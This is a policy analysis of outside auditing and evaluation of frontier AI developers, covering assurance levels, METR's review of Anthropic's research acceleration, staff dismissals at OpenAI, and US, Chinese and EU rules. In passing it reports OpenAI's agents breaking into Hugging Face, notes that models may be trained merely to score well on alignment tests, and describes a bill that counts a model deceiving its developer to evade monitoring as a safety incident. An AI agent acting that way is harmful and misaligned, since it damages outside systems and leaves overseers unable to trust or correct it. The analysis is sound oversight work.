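A reader who learns that outsiders "assessed" a company may not know whether the assessment involved two weeks with one model or three months with the company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
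| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mainly about a particular system | Much of what the company says | Whether claims about that system seem sound | Yes, at the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including about the company as a whole | Less of what the company says | How well the company manages its risks more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
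| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and company processes | Few assumptions | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect serious deception | Nothing that would allow serious deception | That the company has not misled the auditor in any important way | Not yet |

The information can include the model's internals, how the company trained the model, how the company divides its computing power, records of the company's decisions, and interviews with staff. Auditors need more of this information at each successive level. Some auditors could see the most sensitive material only on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or could use an AI model to summarise documents that the company cannot share.

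Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI. At that level, the auditor relies heavily on the company to say what exists, so a company might well be able to hide a second, more capable model. METR's longer visits in 2026 gave it more access than a typical AAL-1 evaluation. The visits still fall short of a full AAL-2 audit because each covered only part of a company's risks and METR relied on the company's records.

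In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for audits. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk. For example, companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

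This is a good reason not to treat an audit certificate as proof of safety, but it is a weaker objection to auditing security controls or decision records, which have clearer standards. Companies also sometimes make claims precise enough to check, as Anthropic did about the speed of its research.

### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, gives outside assessors a more modest role than Brundage and colleagues do. An assessor may confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining how it reasons from the evidence to the conclusion. It may make the evidence more robust by testing the model with its own methods, including attempts to defeat the safeguards. Or the assessor may supplement the developer's team with specialists or extra staff.

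The Forum acknowledges that each kind of confirmation has limits. Rerunning a test may require a nearly identical model and the exact original prompts, which the developer may not be able to share securely. A review of the methods won't reveal mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. A review of the whole argument relies on documents that describe how safeguards are supposed to work, but the safeguards may behave differently under attack.

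Reviewing an argument can still be useful. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's February analysis of the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and earlier findings that people answer such surveys inaccurately. The analysis also did not account for the possibility that research could speed up considerably before AI fully automated it.

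METR did not decide whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of that report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company.

The Forum and the audit advocates disagree mainly about who should be in charge of outside evaluations. The Forum would have developers bring in outsiders "where appropriate", at the times and in the depth most likely to produce useful results. Their work would supplement internal assessment, and the Forum's proposals don't cover broader auditing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and criteria, widen the scope when they find a problem, and examine the company as a whole. They would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

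Developers have some reason for caution, because different assessors' results are hard to compare without technical standards. The Forum's approach may suit a company that wants to improve its own tests, but a regulator needs more independence. A developer that decides when outside help is useful can leave out the model or subject that most needs scrutiny. Evidence from assessors who only supplement the developer's team is particularly weak for a regulator's purposes, because it is in effect the developer's own.

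### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's most ambitious company assessment so far examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. If AI is helping to build its successors, dangerous capabilities could appear sooner than regulators expect.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to do the work while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

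Anthropic's data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't ask for or receive access to the models themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though it gave METR more than METR had expected. The date each model became available to most employees was useful because outsiders who watch only public releases can't see how long a model has already been helping to build the next one.

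Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate draws partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
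|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The confidence interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later improvement look larger than it was. Because the benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, the finding may not carry over to more complex work, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

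METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but that other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

### What a reader of the public version can conclude

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could tell readers that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

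METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also found many of METR's conclusions similar to his own.

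A regulator with only the public version could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's progress had accelerated, because all the published estimates are above 1. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Suppose the regulator used to require new tests every six months. To allow the same amount of progress between tests, it would now have to require them about every four and a half months if the true figure is 1.3, every three months if it is 2, and every two months if it is 3.

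The public evidence is weakest on the cause. The regulator could not check how METR arrived at 80%, or whether another expert would read the hidden evidence differently. Another expert might, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions prevent an outsider from detecting an honest mistake by METR, though they don't suggest that METR was dishonest.

METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report shows what access can add. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In the private version, its best estimate of the speedup was just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was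 above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators.

METR suggested that describing the figure as roughly two would have been more informative than "not yet twice", which is true of 1.97 but also of 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

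That review appeared on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the risk report. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in nearly six months. A regulator relying on the August wording would have reacted slowly, even though Anthropic had made no plainly false statement.

The reason for the redactions also applies much less to a regulator that can keep secrets than to the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some regulators should receive audit reports in full while others see a shorter version. Full publication would let independent scientists check the evaluators, which Cotra considers essential for exposing evaluators that are too friendly to companies. But it would also inform competitors, and the details that show how a company speeds up its research may be the same ones a reader needs to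 check METR's estimate.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees to explain the records to them. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can talk to evaluators.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

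OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company did not give more specific reasons.

Korbak said he was told that OpenAI dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

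These accounts conflict on the central point, and an outsider can't tell which is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint even if everything the researchers shared concerned safety. Evaluators hold secrets that other people want. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an API key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

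Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly. The three researchers wrote that communications about their departure had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". An employee who doesn't know what the three were dismissed for may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

This would hurt evaluators because they often don't know what to ask for. If a developer ran a worrying test and left it out of its report, an evaluator who requested the records behind the report would not find it, but an employee might mention it. Staff can also explain the numbers in ways that benchmark scores alone could not suggest. At Anthropic, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration.

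Employees can be wrong. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, and METR treated this as very loose evidence. An evaluator needs both interviews and records so it can check one against the other.

Boeing's certification engineers faced similar pressure, and many worried about the consequences of reporting it. A developer could reduce the problem by signing an advance agreement with the evaluator on which subjects staff may discuss without permission and who decides doubtful cases. Employees would then know whether an answer was allowed before they gave it, and the company could still punish someone who leaked a trade secret.

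## What do governments now require of frontier AI developers?

Outside evaluators mostly see what developers agree to show them, and few laws have changed that. As of December 2026, no US statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model, and the first US law to require outside audits will not require them until 2028. China reviews many public AI services before launch. The EU lets developers release a model first but can later order it off the market.

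### Federal testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tests frontier models but has no power to demand them, so it relies on agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and gave it access to major new models before and after release. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the leading developers were all submitting models voluntarily.

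Ball and Frazier also asked whether the president could make such testing compulsory under existing law. The most likely basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden had used in 2023 to require AI testing, under an order that President Trump rescinded in 2025. The Act lets the government give defence contracts priority, subsidise critical goods and collect information from industry. Ball and Frazier thought the power to collect information was meant for finding weak points in supply chains and did not fit an order to hand over an AI model.

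They instead proposed a voluntary test two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that a model could threaten critical systems, the release could still go ahead, but CAISI would tell the US cybersecurity agency, which could use an emergency fund to help exposed organisations prepare.

Participation is also voluntary under the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the president withdrew it hours before a signing ceremony in May because of concerns that it would slow US companies in their race with China, according to Just Security. The final order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

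The order left the details to a framework, which the administration reportedly finished in early August but did not publish. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still did not know in October which models the framework covered or who had seen it. It was also unclear whether participating companies could still share their models with foreign governments, which matters to the UK's AISI because it tests American models. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release the framework.

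### Is this a licensing system?

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July. Ball and Frazier had not discussed export controls among the powers the president might use.

On 26 June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch and had limited it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

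*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government decides what requirements a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a think tank highly critical of the president, and Adam Conner, who wrote the article, also wrote the October analysis of the unpublished framework. But the article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

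The first argument against the label is the order's own text, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". No developer has a legal duty to apply. The government has used export controls against one company, but those are a separate power. Before the government imposed those controls, Just Security made the opposite complaint to Conner's, arguing that a voluntary review cannot stop a reckless developer or one that changes its mind about cooperating.

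Conner's description fits what happened in June and July. A developer that ignored a government request after 12 June had good reason to expect an order, so a request worked much like a refusal of permission. But two releases are too few to show that a settled system exists.

The arrangement also lacks most of what makes licensing useful for judging evidence. A drug company knows what kind of trial the FDA expects, has a deadline for the decision, and learns what is missing if the agency rejects its application. An AI developer under the unpublished framework may learn some of this privately, but outsiders cannot check whether the government tested the model itself or relied on the developer's results, or whether a rival with similar results received the same treatment.

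### China's filing system

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most public chatbots. The rules do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

The developer does the assessment with its own staff or hires an outside assessor. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 sets out the tests in detail, and a national standard that grew out of it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document has numerical pass marks:

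- **Training data.** People read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.
- **Answers.** The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 that covers 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another 300 that it should answer.

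The last rule prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

The developer sends its report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It also submits its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for the people who label training data. Officials test the service with their own questions, many of them political. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the file to the national regulator, which can test the service again. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

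These repeat tests are a kind of back-check, and they matter because the developer writes its own question bank. A service that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time has only about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% mark by luck on 1,000 questions. But a developer can adjust its filters until the model does well on questions the developer already has, which is harder to do with questions that only the officials know.

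China's arrangement is the closest now in force to the FDA's premarket clearance. The state sets the standard, the developer collects most of the evidence, and officials retest some of it before deciding. But the tests mainly cover the content the service generates. The 31 risks include political content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A model could pass every test and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. Another government could copy the procedure but would need different tests for severe risks.

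### California and New York require published frameworks

US states have started by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new model. The framework covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

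The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill sets no particular standard for these documents. A company has to explain whether and how it manages the risks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that a company could comply by saying it does almost nothing about the risks because it considers them unimportant. It also warns that, without outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

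*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains why SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, and AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could entrench bad policy. Lawmakers can use the disclosed evidence to write better rules later. The approach also needs public bodies that can verify what companies report.

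New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Large developers must also register with the state and help pay for the state's oversight of them. California's law limits penalties to $1 million, while New York's allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

California and New York both considered mandatory audits and dropped them. One version of California's SB 53 would have required a yearly outside audit, with access to whatever the auditor reasonably needed and a report to the attorney general. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

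### Illinois requires audits from 2028

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the rest of the law takes effect a year earlier, but Cooley, another law firm, gives 2028 for the whole law.

The thresholds for computation and revenue are the same as in California. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important departures, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for this work.

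The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill that also covers the Illinois one, lists further requirements for the audit report. The report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the method and the information they reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. These details would help a reader tell whether the auditor inspected the company's records or mostly interviewed its managers.

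The two law firms describe the state's access differently. According to DLA Piper, the developer first redacts the report, for example to protect trade secrets or security, then sends that version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the full text, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. Cooley says the developer publishes a redacted version and provides "the audit report" to the two offices.

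If DLA Piper is right, Illinois officials could be in the same position as public readers of METR's report on Anthropic, who could not see most of the evidence METR found most informative. The developer must describe its redactions and justify them where it can, but officials can't easily judge the justification without seeing the redacted material.

Illinois also requires developers themselves to report faster and more regularly. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state will therefore receive information about some models that a developer has not put on sale.

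### New York's audit bill

*S. 10373* (2026), a New York State Senate bill, would restore outside verification in the state. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in May, and it went to the Senate's internet and technology committee. It had not become law by 22 July, when DLA Piper described the Illinois law as the only US AI law requiring third-party audits.

The New York bill gives the state clearer access to the verifier's report than DLA Piper finds in the Illinois law. The developer would have to keep the report for at least five years and let officials inspect an unredacted copy on request. The state could withhold the report from public records requests, so officials could read trade secrets without having to release them. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary.

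The verifier would also check whether the company's redactions of its own published documents were lawful, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the findings. That could matter in a case like Anthropic's August risk report, where the public wording was "not yet twice" and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

The developer would choose and pay the verifier but could not make payment depend on the result. Neither could have a financial stake in the other. These rules would remove the crudest incentives to favor the developer, but a verifier would still want the next year's contract. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could temporarily bar a verifier's staff from taking a job with a developer.

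### A company's own framework or a public standard

The audits in Illinois and the New York bill check whether a company kept its own promises. An auditor can report that a company did everything it promised without saying whether the promises were good enough.

Suppose Developer A promises to test its models for two risks and does so, while Developer B promises to test for ten and tests for nine. If auditors check each company against its own framework, A complies and B does not, even though B tested for more risks. If a public standard instead required tests for eight named risks, A would fail, and B would pass if its nine tests covered those eight.

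Auditing companies against their own frameworks can therefore discourage ambitious promises. A company can also reduce its risk of a bad report by being vague. NYU Stern's center cites a framework that says the company "may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could find that the company had broken that commitment. A company might also weaken a promise before the audit, so the auditor should check which version applied when the company made each decision.

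These audits can still reveal that a developer skipped a test it had publicly said it would run, or that the person who was supposed to be able to stop a release couldn't. Lawmakers can also introduce them without first agreeing on how safe a model has to be. The Gujarat audits were different because every factory had to meet legal limits on pollution, whatever its managers had promised.

A public standard lets a regulator compare companies and reject any whose precautions are too weak. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is very difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. If the standard requires a poor test, every developer may pass it with a model that is still dangerous.

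Lawmakers can specify the subjects a framework must cover and the minimum detail it must give, while leaving the method to the company. For example, a law could require each framework to state the result at which the company would delay a release. An auditor could then check whether the framework set this threshold and whether the company followed it. The New York bill takes a small step in this direction by having the verifier identify where the framework needs more clarity and detail.

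### Who may call themselves an auditor

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813 deals with how outside bodies assess AI systems.

The committee's analysis describes SB 813 as it stood in July. A seven-member commission, due by July 2027, would write minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it. Auditors with proven expertise could become independent verification organisations (IVOs) and assess systems against the advanced standards. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors or removing them from the register for reasons such as misrepresenting something important in a report.

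SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these auditors. The July text offered a modest incentive by making an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Other laws could later require audits that use the same standards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects more required audits to follow.

Business groups objected to the plan. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not have the expertise to judge AI standards in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. In response, the committee suggested working groups of specialists. TechNet, a trade association, warned of conflicting state rules, since Ohio was considering an IVO bill and Connecticut a pilot programme. Virginia has passed a law requiring officials to study whether IVOs would work.

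Industry groups also said in a letter about AB 1405 that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures or rules of professional conduct. Opponents in Illinois argued similarly against compulsory audits. NYU Stern's center replied that the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare, and that a legal requirement will create demand for their work. Both points are reasonable, but the EU's shortage of medical device certifiers shows that demand does not always produce enough competent assessors by the deadline.

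### The federal drafts

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted material, staff and records. The IVO would check compliance with the Act and assess whether the developer's framework, governance and precautions were adequate. Assessing adequacy would answer the main objection to auditing a company only against its own promises, but the IVO would need some basis for deciding what is adequate.

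The draft would establish CAISI in law and have it license the IVOs, set rules on conflicts of interest, receive the IVOs' results and suspend those that broke the rules. If an audit revealed a violation, CAISI could refer it to the attorney general. CAISI would publish findings periodically and only in combined form, so the public might not learn how a particular company had done.

*The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a later bill, and the text on Trahan's website is dated 22 July. Its list of critical safety incidents includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Deception counts only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and substantially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

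Congress has passed neither. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that at the end of September Congress was at an impasse on AI and President Trump opposed federal legislation.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models only since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

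The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. The developer must evaluate the model, which includes trying to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

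These rules are separate from the Act's system for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, which requires a formal assessment of some products before sale. A frontier model doesn't need a certificate just because it is powerful.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, generally requires an outside evaluator for these models, though the Act itself does not. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code, or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

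A developer that has signed the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The developer chooses the evaluators. It does not need them if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, found none and told the AI Office. The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from delaying every release, but a developer may have little reason to search hard.

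The Code falls between judging a company against its own framework and judging it against a public standard. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable and explains its reasons in a report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model.

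The AI Office does not have to accept the report. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model through an API or more directly, including access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

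Outside China, the EU gives its regulator the strongest legal access of any arrangement covered here, but it does not require the regulator to make a decision before a model is released. A recall would come too late if people had already downloaded the model's weights.

### The pledge to hire auditors

While federal legislation stalled, the White House negotiated the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a pledge that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September 2026. It covers technical controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that neither the signatories nor the government announced any means of enforcing it.

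The pledge had no dates until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies then agreed on these deadlines with a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force:

| Due by the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan with dates for its technical controls |
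| January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to convene the independent board committee |

A company has to hire an auditor one month before it needs to have internal standards for its controls, so some auditors may start work without knowing what they will check. There is no set date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then go a year without an audit report.

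An outside auditor with access to the board could still be useful, because they could take staff concerns about security to directors who were not in charge of the release. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored such concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the task force has also told the companies to report incidents.

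### The requirements compared

The table shows the requirements as of early December 2026. "Large developers" are those above the US states' thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

| Arrangement and status | Who is covered | Who picks and pays the assessor | What is checked, and against whose standard | Assessor's access | Who sees the report | Penalty | Can a bad result stop release? |
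|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal testing (voluntary) | Developers that agree | Government does the testing | Mainly cyber capabilities; government's classified test | Model, up to 30 days before release | Government | None under the order | Not under the order, but export controls removed two models |
| China's filing system (in force) | Public services that could influence opinion | Developer tests or hires an assessor; officials re-test | Data, answers and refusals; national standard | Developer's data and service; officials can query the service | Regulator | Warning, correction order or suspension | Yes |
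| California SB 53 (in force) | Mainly large developers | No assessor required | Developer's own framework | None required | No audit report; public sees the framework | Up to $1 million | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed) | Auditors; audits are optional | Developer | State law or state standards | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | Auditor can lose registration | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mainly large developers | No assessor required | Developer's own framework | None required | No audit report; public sees the framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
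| New York S. 10373 (bill) | Large developers | Developer; state accreditation from 2029 | Developer's own framework and public statements | Unredacted documents and other necessary material | Officials on request; public gets a summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large developers | Developer | Legal duties and developer's own framework | All necessary material | Officials, perhaps redacted; public gets a redacted copy | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
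| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large frontier developers | Developer, from licensed IVOs | The Act, and whether the framework is adequate | Unredacted material, staff and records | CAISI; public gets combined findings | Referral to the attorney general | Not automatically |
| EU AI Act and Code (enforceable since August 2026) | Models with systemic risk | Developer under the Code; AI Office can appoint its own experts | Four named risks; developer's limits, subject to AI Office review | AI Office can demand the model and source code | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Not beforehand, but the AI Office can order withdrawal |
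| Joint Commitment (voluntary) | Six companies | Company | Company's controls and internal standards | Only broad terms announced | Board committee reviews progress | None | No |

Wherever the table includes a private auditor, the developer chooses and pays that auditor. State accreditation or a federal licence would exclude the least suitable auditors, but developers could still pick the most lenient of the rest. None of these arrangements includes the random assignment or central payment that the researchers introduced in Gujarat.

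The state penalties are also small. If officials catch 5% of false reports, a $3 million fine costs a dishonest developer an average of $150,000 per false report. A company with billions in revenue could easily gain more than that from a false report that brings a release forward by a day. The deterrent is somewhat larger than the average fine, because a developer could be fined for several violations and a public case would damage its reputation.

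For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion. With the same 5% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $75 million, which is 500 times as high but still too low to deter a false report worth $100 million to the company. The AI Office's power to withdraw a model could be a stronger deterrent if developers believe the office would cut off European customers from a model they use every day.

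## Which tasks should the regulator keep?

Even if lawmakers stopped developers from choosing and paying their auditors, they would still have to decide which work should go to private auditors. Stein and colleagues divide an assessment into designing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. To decide who should do each, they looked at how governments share out this work in other industries.

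### Nine auditing regimes

They compared eight US regimes and one from the EU. Four factors made up what they call "criticality", and for each they found a rough measure:

- **Severity of harm to outsiders:** the likelihood and impact of a related accident in the UK's register of national risks.
- **Uncertainty:** the length of the international standards for the field, and the share still being drafted.
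- **Cost of verification:** how invasive the tests are, from checking logic on paper to experiments in real conditions.
- **Sensitivity of information:** the strictest official secrecy rules that apply to it.

They also scored how few companies dominate the market, how rare the auditors' skills are, and how much attention the public pays. Each factor received a score of 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high).

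| Regime | Average score | Steps the regulator takes part in |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | All three |
| Aircraft certification | 2.4 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.3 | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | All three |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | Two |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 1.9 | Setting the rules |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | Setting the rules |
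| Company accounts | 1.4 | Setting the rules |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Setting the rules |

Regulators do more of the work themselves where the scores are higher. But there are only nine cases, and some of the measures are odd. The researchers scored medical software as high for harm using a register entry about accidents with dangerous goods. They also treated long technical standards as a sign of uncertainty, though long standards could equally mean engineers understand a hazard well.

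Stein and colleagues assumed that oversight works when the type of auditor suits the industry and described what governments do, but they did not measure whether any of these regimes worked. Credit ratings are a reason for caution. The regulator leaves the judging to private agencies, which the issuers of securities usually pay. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 later lost it. A regulator's involvement doesn't guarantee success either, since the FAA approved the 737 MAX even though aircraft certification comes second in the table.

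### A three-step rule and its result for AI

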